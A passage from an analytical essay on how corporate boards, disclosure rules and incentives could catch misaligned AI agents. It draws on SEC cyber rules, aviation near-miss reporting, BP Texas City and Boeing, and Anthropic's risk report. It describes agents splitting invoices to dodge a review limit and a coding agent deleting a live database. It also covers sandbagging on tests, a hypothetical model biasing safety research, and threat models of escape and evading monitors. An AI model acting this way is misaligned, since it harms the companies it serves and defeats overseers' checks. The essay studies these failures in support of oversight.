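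The reporting deadline runs from when the company decides that the incident is material, which may be well after it discovers it. To discourage stalling, the SEC requires companies to decide without unreasonable delay. A company can also postpone its report if the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety. AT&T learned on 19 April 2024 that a hacker claimed to have copied its call logs, but it did not tell investors until 12 July, after the Justice Department had twice approved a delay.

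The second part is Item 106 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main collection of disclosure requirements. Each year, companies must describe any processes they have for finding and managing material cyber risks, how the board oversees those risks, and what managers do about them. They must also state whether cyber threats have materially affected the business or are reasonably likely to. These requirements apply even to companies that have never been attacked. The SEC dropped a proposal that companies also disclose their directors' cybersecurity expertise.

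### What 3,440 yearly accounts contain

Haapamäki and Sihvonen studied the yearly accounts that companies filed in 2024, the first year of the requirement. They began with 5,248 filings and excluded those from very small companies, companies with missing financial data, and entities such as shell companies and funds, which left 3,440.

They measured each account's length, "bloat" and specificity. The average length was 739 words. Bloat is the proportion of the text that disappears when a language model summarises it, so a 700-word account that shrinks to 280 words has a bloat of 0.6. The average was 0.59. Earlier research found 0.79 for the section of the annual report in which managers discuss the company's results, so the cybersecurity accounts contain less padding than that section. Specificity is the number of concrete details, such as names, dates and amounts, divided by the number of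 words. It averaged 0.05, or one detail in every 20 words.

Larger and more profitable companies wrote longer and more specific accounts, as did companies whose boards had a risk committee. Companies' accounts also tended to resemble those of their closest competitors. Companies whose earlier reports contained more legal language wrote shorter and less specific accounts, which fits the idea that fear of lawsuits makes companies cautious.

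Neither past cyber incidents nor known weaknesses in a company's IT controls predicted how long or specific its account would be. Haapamäki and Sihvonen suggest that the rule sets a minimum that every company has to meet, so those with past breaches no longer stand out. They add that companies may be sensible to keep their accounts vague to avoid helping attackers. Either way, investors can't tell from the amount of detail which companies are in most danger. Together, all the factors in the study explain only 16% to 18% of the differences between accounts.

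The rule produced new information. The typical company kept its existing warnings about cyber risk, which grew from 25 sentences to 26, and added 29 sentences in the new section. About three quarters of the sentences in those warnings describe threats in general terms. In the new section, 43% of sentences describe processes for managing risk, 20% the board's oversight and 13% management's role.

Only 2% of the sentences cover escalation, meaning how staff report an incident to more senior people. That is less than one sentence in an account of 29. Some of the sentences about board oversight probably also mention how directors get their information, but companies still write much more about the people at each end of the reporting line than about how information passes between them.

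Investors barely reacted to these disclosures. Haapamäki and Sihvonen examined the three days around each of 1,204 filings that did not coincide with earnings announcements, and found that longer or more specific disclosures were not followed by larger price movements or heavier trading. By contrast, a review of 45 studies found that news of an actual breach significantly lowered the company's share price in about three quarters of cases. The null result is not conclusive, because an annual report contains much other news and a small reaction to one or two pages would be hard to detect. Investors may also have learned what mattered from earlier incident reports.

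The researchers also interviewed four practitioners, three of them from the cybersecurity industry. The practitioners thought companies treated the accounts mainly as an obligation, but they saw some value in making companies document who is responsible for what. They expected this to help boards more than investors. If they are right, a study of share prices would miss the rule's main benefit, but four interviews are weak evidence.

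### Mandatory and voluntary incident reports

At first, some companies used Item 1.05 for incidents they did not consider material. Microsoft filed under it in January 2024, after Russian state-backed hackers had read senior executives' emails, while stating that the attack had not materially affected its operations. In May 2024, Erik Gerding, who ran the SEC's corporate finance division, asked companies to keep Item 1.05 for material incidents so that investors could more easily tell serious incidents from minor ones. Companies could report other incidents under Item 8.01, a voluntary heading for miscellaneous events. They followed his advice, according to Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025), a law firm's review of the first year.

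Debevoise also tracks these filings. According to compliancehub.wiki, by 21 May 2026 its tracker listed 29 companies that had reported incidents under Item 1.05 and 50 that had used Item 8.01, including five that had used both. The 29 mandatory reports cover 29 months, or about one a month across all US public companies.

The larger number of voluntary reports suggests that companies will disclose more than they have to if they can do so without declaring an incident material. But at most five of the 50 went on to report a material incident. The filings alone don't show whether the other incidents were minor or the companies were reluctant to call them material.

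A board could use the same arrangement, with one heading for events that need a decision and another for events that directors should only know about. With only the first heading, staff would have to exaggerate a small but odd event or leave it out. If staff put everything under one heading, directors could mistake minor events for serious ones and vice versa, as Gerding warned investors might.

### Warnings that stopped halfway

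The SEC's enforcement cases show how news can get stuck inside a company. In 2020, Russian hackers hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, whose software many organisations use to manage their networks. In October 2024, four technology companies settled charges that they had misled investors about related intrusions into their own systems. Unisys paid $4 million, and Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast paid about $1 million each, without admitting or denying the findings. The cases concerned events before the 2023 rule took effect.

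Unisys described cyberattacks as a hypothetical risk, although it knew hackers had broken in twice and taken gigabytes of data. The SEC also found that the company had no criteria for deciding which incidents its security staff should report outside their department. Without such criteria, a lawyer could write in good faith that an attack "could" happen while colleagues were still responding to one.

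SolarWinds gave each incident a severity score and reported those above a certain level to top executives. When the SEC sued the company and its head of security in 2023, it alleged that in 2020 staff had scored two attacks on customers too low, so neither was reported to the chief executive. Both turned out to be early signs of the larger attack. In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed this claim and most of the others, reasoning that a few mistakes did not prove that the reporting system was badly designed. The SEC dropped the rest of the case on 20 November 2025, according to uinat.pages.dev's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules 2026 Update*.

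The judge was deciding whether SolarWinds had broken the law, and a board might want a higher standard than that. Someone scoring each attack alone could see it as minor. But two customers had similar trouble within a few months, and a system that scores incidents one at a time has no place to record that pattern.

The SEC has since become less aggressive. Ervine (2026), in *Our Proxy Disclosure & Executive Compensation Conferences*, summarises recent remarks by its enforcement staff, who say they are concentrating on ordinary securities fraud. They may also decline to pursue a company that finds and fixes its own problem before investors suffer. This makes it safer for companies to be candid, but also reduces the risk of staying quiet.

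### The attempt to repeal the rule

In January 2026, SEC Chairman Atkins opened a review of all of Regulation S-K. His *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* cites the Supreme Court's warning in *TSC Industries v. Northway* about burying shareholders in immaterial information. That warning is also the best argument for giving boards short summaries, since people who receive too much information can miss the part that matters. Dunshee (2026) reports that Commissioner Mark Uyeda suggested streamlining Item 106 and argued that disclosure rules should not drive what companies do.

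Five trade groups for banks and securities firms went further in a joint letter of 10 April, SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026). According to a summary by freewritings.law, they asked the SEC to repeal both Item 106 and Item 1.05. They argue that no other single risk has its own requirement of this kind, and that the annual disclosures have converged on boilerplate. They also say the four-day deadline forces companies to publish incomplete facts while still fighting an attack, and then exposes them to lawsuits over what they wrote.

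The research partly supports the critics' complaint about boilerplate, since companies' disclosures resemble their competitors' and investors hardly react to them. But Haapamäki and Sihvonen also found that most of the content was new, so repeal would remove information that the older rules had not produced. The objection that the rules single out one risk would apply equally to a separate disclosure requirement for AI or misalignment.

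If the SEC won't repeal the rule, the groups want it to cover only incidents that cause "actual harm" and material disruption, which would exclude near misses.

As of early December 2026, the SEC does not appear to have proposed any change to the cybersecurity rule. Its agenda listed a proposal on disclosure practices for October 2026, according to Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda*, and Hunton's *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies* named cybersecurity as a possible topic. The SEC published *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) in November, but that proposal would not change Item 106. Both parts of the cybersecurity rule remain in force, and they will almost certainly still apply to the annual reports due in early 2027 because a repeal would need a period for public comment.

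### Whether disclosure changes what companies do

There seems to be no good evidence yet that the 2023 rule made companies more secure. To test this, researchers would need a measure such as insurance claims rather than counts of reported incidents, because the rule itself changes how many incidents companies report. They would also need a comparison group, which is hard to find because the rule took effect for nearly all listed companies at about the same time.

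Some encouraging evidence comes from older US state laws that require companies to tell consumers when their data has leaked. States adopted these laws at different times. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) uses those differences to estimate that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by about 6%. Some of that reduction may have come from consumers protecting themselves after a warning rather than from companies improving their security.

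The evidence is stronger for the UK's 2013 requirement that companies state their greenhouse gas emissions in annual reports. *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar et al., 2021) compared how emissions changed after the requirement took effect at the companies it covers and at similar European companies. It estimated that the requirement reduced emissions by about 8%, with no significant change in the British companies' gross margins.

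Both groups owned plants in the European Union's carbon market, and those plants already had to report verified emissions. Downar and colleagues could therefore measure emissions without relying on the companies' annual reports. Because both groups were in the same carbon market, the price of carbon is also less likely to explain the difference between them, although other British policies could account for some of it.

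Each plant's emissions were already in a public registry before 2013. The new rule added a company-wide total, in a document that directors approve and investors read. In this case, a short summary seems to have changed behaviour in a way that the detailed record had not.

The SEC might not count this as a success. When it proposed rescinding its climate disclosure rules in May 2026, it said that disclosure duties should "avoid the practical effect of dictating corporate behavior" (Newsfile, *SEC Proposes Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*, 2026). Someone who wants a summary to prevent AI failures is hoping for that effect.

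The British rule changed behaviour while Item 106 may not have, probably because the two rules require different kinds of disclosure. Under the British rule, readers can compare a company's total emissions in tonnes with last year's figure and with a competitor's, and the only honest way to lower the total is to emit less. A company can satisfy Item 106 by describing its committees, even if its systems are insecure.

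A company could report the share of its AI agents' work that it monitors, which rises only if the company monitors more of it. The number of times agents bypassed a control is a riskier target, because managers can lower it by checking less.

### What falls below the materiality trigger

The SEC originally proposed requiring companies to disclose small incidents that became material when added together. It dropped this idea after companies objected. They face constant trivial attacks, and tracking every one in case the total became material would have been expensive. The final rule still treats a series of related events as one incident, for example when the same attacker keeps returning or several attackers exploit the same weakness.

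The manufacturer whose agent splits disputed invoices shows how much this leaves out. Suppose the company makes a pre-tax profit of $400 million a year. Accountants often start from 5% of that profit, here $20 million, when judging whether an amount is material. At the top of the estimated range, the agent would split 500 bills a year, worth $7.5 million in total. Even if the company treated them all as one related series, the total would be well below $20 million, and the company probably owed its suppliers some of the money anyway.

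In the worst case, the same behaviour could lead the agent to pay every disputed bill, costing $150 million. That loss would be material, but the company would find out only after losing the money. Under the test in *Basic v. Levinson*, a 14% chance of losing $150 million would count as $21 million, just over the threshold. But a lawyer with no estimate of the chance is unlikely to recommend disclosure.

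A trigger based on losses also leaves the evidence spread across companies. Suppose 50 companies each have two events a year in which an agent gets round a control, and one in a hundred of these events causes a material loss. The rule would then produce an average of one public report a year, and none in 37% of years. The other 99 or so events would be known only to the companies where they happened. Each company would have seen only two, and might reasonably take them for flukes.

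OpenAI's near miss in late May 2026, when agents reached the internet, was an event of this kind. It cost the company almost nothing, so a materiality test would not have required OpenAI to report it to anyone, even if it had been a listed company. The break-in at Hugging Face happened about six weeks later.

The break-in itself might also have fallen outside the rule. The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised event that endangers the reporting company's own systems or data. The definition includes accidents, so it does not require a human attacker. But a company whose agents break into another company's systems could argue that only the victim has an incident to report.

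### How aviation collects near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the air traffic controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. They told their company, which warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines.

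The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, was meant to close that gap. Pilots, controllers and other aviation workers can report anything they think was unsafe, whether or not it caused harm. The reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish the people who file them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration, which does have that power, generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Analysts read the roughly 100,000 reports now filed each year and send out alerts when they see a hazard.

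This differs from the SEC's rule on almost every point. Individuals report instead of companies, and they don't have to decide whether an event was important. They get some protection for reporting, whereas a company that files under Item 1.05 may be sued as a result.

Flying has become much safer since 1976, but it is hard to say how many crashes the system has prevented, because better aircraft, navigation equipment and training also contributed. Reports to the system are good evidence that a hazard exists, but their number is a poor measure of how often it occurs, because reporting is voluntary.

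A 2022 US law provides for companies in critical industries to report significant cyber incidents to the government's cybersecurity agency within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24 hours. The SEC notes that these reports stay confidential, although the cybersecurity agency can share anonymised information. Under some newer laws on AI incidents, reports also go to a government office instead of to investors.

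### Where AI agents differ from hackers and pilots

Cyberattacks usually come from outside attackers, and investigators have decades of experience tracing them. They look for unfamiliar software, strange logins and data leaving the network, and they share catalogues of known weaknesses and methods. An AI agent works from an account the company gave it, so its actions can look routine in the logs. Even after finding an odd action, the company has to decide whether the agent acted against the company's intentions or just made an error. At PocketOS, this was still unclear after the agent had written its own explanation.

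A hacked company can expect some sympathy, but a company that reports a misaligned agent is reporting a fault in a system it chose to build or use, so it has more reason to call the event a glitch.

In other ways, misalignment should be easier to report than a cyberattack. There is no intruder still inside the network for a public statement to tip off, a risk that was one of the main objections to the four-day deadline. Investigators can also often run the same agent on the same task again to see what it does, which they can't do with a hacker.

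Aviation's approach depends on people noticing near misses, as a pilot who narrowly avoids a mountain usually does. Staff at the manufacturer would see only that the agent had cleared its invoices quickly, so inviting them to report near misses would reveal few cases of splitting unless someone was also checking for it.

An internal rule for AI agents could therefore depend on what an agent did, regardless of how much harm resulted. Staff might have to report any case in which an agent gets round a control, uses access that its task did not require, alters the record of its own actions, or carries on after someone tells it to stop. This would produce far too many reports for a board. At a rate of 2%, the manufacturer would have 200 splits a year. Someone below the board would have to read the reports, as NASA's analysts do, and pass on the patterns with a few examples.

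The rule would also have to specify how much checking staff do. If the agent splits 2% of disputed invoices, a manual audit of 200 has a 98% chance of finding at least one split, while an audit of 20 has only a 33% chance. A report of "no cases found" would be reassuring after the larger audit, but the smaller one would probably find nothing even if the agent was splitting bills every week.

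## Following a board's question through to the work it directs

A rule on what staff must report helps a board only if someone is looking for the problem. At the manufacturer whose agent splits invoices, finding the splits requires hours of manual checking that staff would otherwise spend on other work. Boards influence whether staff spend that time through what they ask about and reward. If companies mainly prevent the failures their directors ask about, leaving misalignment off the list means they will do little to prevent it.

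### Rewarding one task out of two

The standard economic account of this problem is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which models an employee who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. Its main example is a plan to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to drop whatever the tests don't cover, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Teachers may also cheat. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina gave her pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

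In the model, the employee decides how much effort to put into each task, and the employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured results. When the employer can measure only one of two tasks, and the employee does not mind uncertain pay, the best rate for the bonus is

bonus rate = B₁ − B₂ × d

Here B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task, and d is the unmeasured effort lost for each unit of effort the bonus draws into the measured task. Suppose an extra hour on the measured task is worth $50 and takes half an hour from unmeasured work worth $80 an hour. The best bonus is $50 − $40, or $10 an hour. If the extra hour displaced a full hour of unmeasured work, the employer would do better with no bonus. But if work on one task makes the other easier, d is negative and the bonus should be higher.

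Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best for a building contractor if the job is worthless without some unmeasured quality, such as attention to detail, and if every hour spent on measured work leaves an hour less for that quality. The result depends on the assumption that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that an employer can avoid the conflict between measured and unmeasured work by putting easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A company could apply this by assigning work on misalignment to people whose pay does not depend on how many errors they prevent.

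### Ten staff and one question

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has ten people to divide between work on output errors and work on misalignment. Each year, *a* people working on errors prevent losses of 10√*a* points, and *b* people working on misalignment prevent losses of 20√*b* points, where a point is $100,000. Because of the square roots, each person added to a problem prevents less than the one before.

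With *a* people working on errors and *b* on misalignment, the best split is where 5/√*a* equals 10/√*b*, because moving one person either way would then gain nothing. That puts four times as many people on misalignment as on errors.

| Staff on errors | Staff on misalignment | Benefit from errors prevented | Benefit from misalignment prevented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 14.1 | 56.6 | 70.7 |
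| 5 | 5 | 22.4 | 44.7 | 67.1 |
| 8 | 2 | 28.3 | 28.3 | 56.6 |
| 9 | 1 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 |

If the board asks only about errors and managers care only about the board's figure, all ten people will work on errors. The board's figure will rise from 14.1 to 31.6, while the total benefit falls by more than half.

Few managers are that single-minded, and a little independent judgment helps a lot. A manager who gives misalignment only a quarter of its true value will still put two people on it, for a total of 56.6. Even one person raises the total from 31.6 to 50, while lowering the board's figure by only 1.6 points. This result depends on the square roots, which make the first person very effective. A real misalignment team might need several people before it found anything.

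The loss also depends on how much misalignment matters to the company. If work on misalignment were worth 2√*b* instead of 20√*b*, putting everyone on errors would give a total only about 2% below the best possible. A board that thinks its company has little exposure to misalignment could reasonably leave it out, though the arithmetic can't show whether the board is right about that exposure.

### Attention without a bonus

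Most board questions have no bonus tied to them, but Ocasio (1997), in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, offers a reason why they might still affect what people do. He defines attention as noticing and interpreting issues and possible responses, and spending time and effort on them. He argues that people act on what they are attending to, which depends on the situation they are in. The company's rules, resources and relationships determine who encounters which issues, and where. A manager who has to fill in four headings for a quarterly board paper will spend time on those four subjects.

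Ocasio cites field experiments on littering by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues. People littered less in clean places than in dirty ones, and least in clean places with a single piece of litter, apparently because it reminded them of the rule against littering. A board's question might likewise remind engineers who already know about misalignment to act on it. But auditing an agent, unlike refraining from littering, requires a budget.

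The "issues" in Ocasio's account are the categories people have for making sense of events. Even attentive staff may record a split invoice as a payment error if they have no category for misalignment.

Ocasio's account also gives a reason to doubt that boards matter so much. He draws on Herbert Simon's 1947 work, which described major decisions as the product of many smaller ones by individuals and committees, with no single author. An engineer may look into misalignment after a customer complaint or news about another company, even if the board asks only about costs. The board's questions should therefore matter most for work that needs senior approval, such as a new audit team, and least for a problem that one engineer can fix in an afternoon. Ocasio's paper builds a theory from earlier research and does not test this prediction.

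### Injury rates at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's oil refinery in Texas City pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. Faulty instruments failed to show the rising level. The tower overfilled, liquid shot out of a vent stack, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

Refineries distinguish personal safety, which covers accidents such as falls that usually hurt one person, from process safety, which covers the leaks and equipment failures that can cause explosions. After the accident, BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, led by the former US secretary of state James Baker. The panel (2007) found that BP had mainly used injury rates to measure both kinds of safety. Personal safety had improved significantly, and BP wrongly took this as a sign that process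 safety was acceptable too.

In July 2004 the refinery's managers reported a "best ever" injury rate to BP's head of refining. Yet according to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), leaks and similar releases rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP tracked that number but did not use it to manage the refinery. Three people died at the site in 2004, and managers' bonuses still went up.

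One change at the refinery comes close to a test of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. In 2002, staff completed 95% of required process-safety tasks. In 2003, the refinery removed this measure from its bonus formula, and by 2004 the rate had fallen to 79%, below the target of 90%. The manager responsible for process safety linked the fall to the change in the formula. Money was also tight and the refinery had gone through nine plant managers since 1997, which could have contributed, but the fall is in the direction the model predicts.

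BP's vice president for health and safety in refining said executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved. Investigations rarely find such a direct link between a reassuring number and a decision not to act.

Still, many people at BP knew about the danger. Consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees in late 2004 had never seen such "intensity of worry" about catastrophes among the people closest to the equipment. Workers thought managers were "too worried about seat belts". Eight days before the explosion, the refinery's business plan included a warning that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". The refinery's head had argued against a 25% budget cut for 2005 and won back less than half of it. A question from directors about process safety could have strengthened his case, but would have achieved little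 if they had still approved the cut.

The Safety Review Panel found that annual reports to a board committee did discuss process safety, including leaks and overdue inspections. But staff combined the results as they moved up the company, until there were no separate figures for individual refineries. The CSB found that one set of reports to executives and the board did not mention three major accidents at Texas City. So a board can receive reports about process safety and still not learn which refinery is in trouble.

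The regulator also overlooked catastrophic risks. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had promised to take account of them after an explosion killed 23 people at another Texas plant in 1989, but it concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates. It had carried out only one planned process-safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998. After the 2005 explosion, its inspectors found more than 300 serious violations and fined BP $21 million. Inspectors could presumably have found many of these problems a year earlier.

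The CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels* called on BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety and to adopt new safety indicators. Better indicators help only if they are hard to satisfy with paperwork alone. The consultants had found that people at Texas City habitually ticked boxes and then forgot the risk, so a higher completion rate might not always have meant a safer refinery.

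### Safety and the Boeing board

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf for failing in their duty of oversight.

The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that safety was not a regular item at board meetings, and that the audit committee concentrated on financial risks. Management's reports to the board allegedly dealt mostly with production and business results. The shareholders also alleged that the directors treated the first crash as a public relations problem and did not properly investigate whether the aircraft was safe.

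In September 2021, Judge Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery let the claim against the directors go ahead. She reasoned that, if the allegations were true, the directors had failed to set up a system to keep themselves informed about safety and had then ignored the warning of the first crash. She did not decide whether the allegations were true or whether better oversight would have prevented either accident.

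That November, before any trial, the directors agreed to settle for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* (2021). Fox 13 Seattle's *Judge approves $237.5M Boeing settlement with investors over 737 Max* reports that Boeing also had to create a way for employees to raise concerns and add a director with aviation or safety experience.

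Boeing is therefore weaker evidence than Texas City that attention at the top decides what a company prevents. It also shows that such attention is not the only influence. Boeing employed many safety engineers whether or not directors asked about their work, professional standards and government certification directed much of that work, and most of its aircraft had flown safely for decades. The board's question may matter more at a manufacturer that deploys an invoice agent than it did at Boeing, because no established profession or certification system requires anyone to look for misalignment.

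### Which AI risks companies work on

For AI, the closest evidence comes from surveys that ask companies which risks concern them and which they are trying to reduce. According to Oriserve's *McKinsey’s 2026 AI Trust Survey Discovery*, the most common concerns in the consultancy McKinsey's 2026 survey were inaccuracy (74%) and cybersecurity (72%). For nearly every risk, fewer companies were working to reduce it than considered it relevant, so naming a risk is evidently not enough to make a company act on it.

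Companies can also respond to a risk by adopting AI more slowly. According to the website State of AI, nearly two-thirds of respondents to the same survey named security and risk concerns as the main barrier to using AI agents more widely. If a company delays using agents because it fears hackers, it also delays any harm that misaligned agents might cause.

*The state of AI in 2025*, an earlier McKinsey survey by Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025), gives some idea of what makes companies act. According to Winsome Marketing's summary of the results, respondents' organisations were working on an average of four AI risks, up from two in 2022, and these were largely risks that had already caused them trouble. About half of the organisations using AI had suffered at least one bad consequence, most often from inaccuracy.

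This fits a simpler explanation than board attention, which is that companies fix whatever has already hurt them. It could also fit the claim about boards, because a harmful mistake often leads directors to ask questions. The surveys cannot separate the two. Researchers would need to find companies whose boards changed their questions before any incident, then check whether those companies reassigned staff and budgets. The British emissions rule and the change in Texas City's bonus formula are closer to such a test than any of the AI surveys.

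Surveys can also miss misalignment because of the options they offer. McKinsey's 2023 survey listed 13 AI risks, from inaccuracy and cybersecurity to physical safety and political stability, but not misalignment. A manager whose AI agent had gamed its targets might have chosen inaccuracy, or nothing. Later surveys may use different lists, so anyone citing one as evidence that companies do not worry about misalignment should check that the list included it.

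### The case for shared controls

So far, work on errors and work on misalignment have competed for the same people. The best argument against worrying about short lists is that errors and misalignment often call for the same work. Four ordinary controls reduce the harm an AI agent can do, even if nobody knows why it misbehaves: limits on its access, logs of its actions, release in stages, and the ability to undo what it has done.

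A coding agent at PocketOS deleted the live customer database. A token that could manage only web addresses would have prevented the deletion, and it would have worked equally well against a careless agent, a misaligned one or a hacker who had stolen the token. The cloud provider later made such deletions reversible for 48 hours, which helps equally in all three cases.

Staged release can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. The manufacturer could give its agent 500 disputed invoices at first and have staff check every payment. At the 2% rate found in the tests, staff would almost certainly see some splits. They would have to notice that a set of payments looked odd, but they could do that without having heard of misalignment.

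These controls are also practical, because security teams already understand them and have budgets for them, and auditors can test them. Existing lists of board questions cover them fairly well, since most of the questions that indirectly reveal misalignment are about permissions, logs and human approval. A board could do harm by adding a separate heading for misalignment if engineers stopped working on access limits to write a policy on it.

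Holmstrom and Milgrom provide some theoretical support, arguing that employers can use constraints in place of incentives and do so most when performance is hard to measure. A salesperson on commission can have more freedom during working hours than an official on a fixed wage, because the commission already directs the salesperson's effort. By the same reasoning, a company that cannot measure how closely an agent follows its intentions should restrict what the agent can do.

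The Texas City refinery could have installed a control of this kind. Its vent stack had no flare, a device that safely burns off escaping vapour. A flare could have prevented the explosion whatever had caused the tower to overfill. Shared controls work regardless of what the risk is called, but they still need funding, and CSB found that budget pressure had influenced several decisions not to replace the old system.

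### How shared controls change the example

In the worked example, suppose that a share *s* of the work on errors also protects against misalignment. Each person working on errors then also counts as *s* of a person working on misalignment, and the total benefit becomes 10√*a* + 20√(*b* + *sa*). The table compares putting all ten people on errors with the best split.

| Share of error work that also protects against misalignment | Total with all ten on errors | Best possible total | Loss from ignoring misalignment |
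|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 70.7 | 55% |
| 10% | 51.6 | 71.5 | 28% |
| 25% | 63.2 | 73.0 | 13% |
| 50% | 76.3 | 77.5 | 1% |

If the overlap is a half, a board that asks only about errors loses almost nothing. Even an overlap of a tenth halves the loss. But the board's figure for errors is 31.6 in every row, so directors cannot use it to tell which row describes their company.

The overlap depends on how the company deals with errors. At the manufacturer, a better scanner would prevent only misreadings, while a daily cap on payments would limit the cost of both misread and split invoices. A board that asks only for a lower error rate may get the scanner, because it is the quicker way to lower that rate.

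The overlap can also shrink if an agent looks for ways around a control. The manufacturer's $10,000 review limit was a shared control, designed for mistakes and fraud, and the agent avoided it by splitting bills. Suppose a set of checks stops 99% of improper payments, so that only one in a hundred accidental errors gets through. An agent that can try 200 different versions of a payment has about an 87% chance of getting at least one through, if each attempt has an independent 1% chance. The checks are much harder to get around if the first blocked attempt suspends the agent and alerts someone.

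### Failures that ordinary controls do not reach

Some kinds of misalignment involve no forbidden access and no visible damage. One is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. In tests by Apollo Research in 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse on arithmetic problems when it had read that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities.

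If a model knew the right answer in a safety test but gave a wrong one, limits on access would not help, because this requires no extra access. The logs would record the wrong answer but might not show that the model knew the right one. Staged release could make matters worse, since the company might take the poor result as evidence that the model was safe enough for the next stage. The company could withdraw the model later, but it would first need a reason to suspect that the test was wrong.

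A model could also distort research it is assigned. Suppose a developer asks a model to test whether a new training method reduces deception, and the model chooses test cases that make a poor method look good. The model stays within its permissions, and the logs show an ordinary experiment. If the developer then trains other models with the method, deleting the original report will not undo the effect. Another team could repeat a sample of the experiments with its own test cases, but few companies would pay for that if they were only trying to prevent ordinary errors.

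These failures matter more to developers than to most deployers. If a shop's stock-ordering agent performs badly, the shop loses sales and will probably replace the agent, whatever the cause. But a developer may use a model's test results to decide whether to release it, or rely on the model's research to make the next one safer. So the argument for shared controls is strongest for a company whose agents do limited, reversible tasks that people can check, and weakest for a company that uses AI to build and test AI.

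The example can include this difference if misalignment is divided into two equally important parts, one that shared controls reach and one that they do not. Staff on each part prevent losses worth 14.1 times the square root of their number, so *b* staff split equally between the parts prevent the original 20√*b*. Suppose half the work on errors also protects against the first part but none of it protects against the second.

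If all ten people work on errors, the total is now 63.2. If seven stay on errors and three move to the second part, the total rises to 77.4, which is almost the best possible. Nobody needs to work full-time on the first part, because shared controls already cover it well enough. But the board's figure for errors would fall from 31.6 to 26.5, and directors who knew only that figure would think the company had become less safe.

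## Summarising a misalignment assessment for a developer's board, investors and regulators

A developer that uses AI to test and build more AI risks failures that ordinary controls do not cover. Its directors can rarely check the evidence themselves, so they depend on staff summaries. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published its view of misalignment at several lengths, from a single word to 186 pages, so outsiders can compare the versions.

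### How the 186 pages fit together

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models the company had on 15 July. It deals with three "threat models", or ways that AI could contribute to a catastrophe: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development (R&D), and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment section is mostly about Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally.

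Anthropic worries that a model with wide access to an organisation's systems could tamper with them, or with the organisation's decisions, in ways that make serious harm more likely later. It lists eight pathways to such harm, of four kinds: undermining safety research, planting problems in future models, escaping the company's control, and interfering with other AI developers or governments. It excludes honest mistakes, such as an agent wiping a database by accident.

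Anthropic argues that there is little risk from misalignment that someone creates on purpose, or from pathways missing from its list. It then divides the remaining risk by whether staff already know about the misalignment. If they don't, the misalignment could be "pervasive", appearing across many situations, or "context-dependent", appearing only in particular ones. For each type,

expected harm = chance that it exists × harm if it exists × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

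The table gives Anthropic's judgment of each term.

| Type of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if it exists | Would safeguards prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because staff have seen examples | Low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely | Not rated | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, taking chance and harm together | Included in the previous column | Likely |

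The writer Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls this breakdown an accounting identity, which is true by definition and helps only if someone can estimate the terms. He also doubts that the list of eight pathways can be relied on so heavily, because showing that eight imagined failures are unlikely does not rule out the ones nobody imagined. If Anthropic designed its safeguards with those eight in mind, the safeguards may also work less well against other failures.

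### The claim that supports the others

Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the checks staff use to detect and limit bad behaviour. In tests, the models were poor at complex reasoning without writing it down, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and choosing when to misbehave.

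Staff have found little severe misalignment. This is good evidence that there is little to find if models can't hide misbehaviour, but much weaker evidence if they can. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if models could hide misbehaviour.

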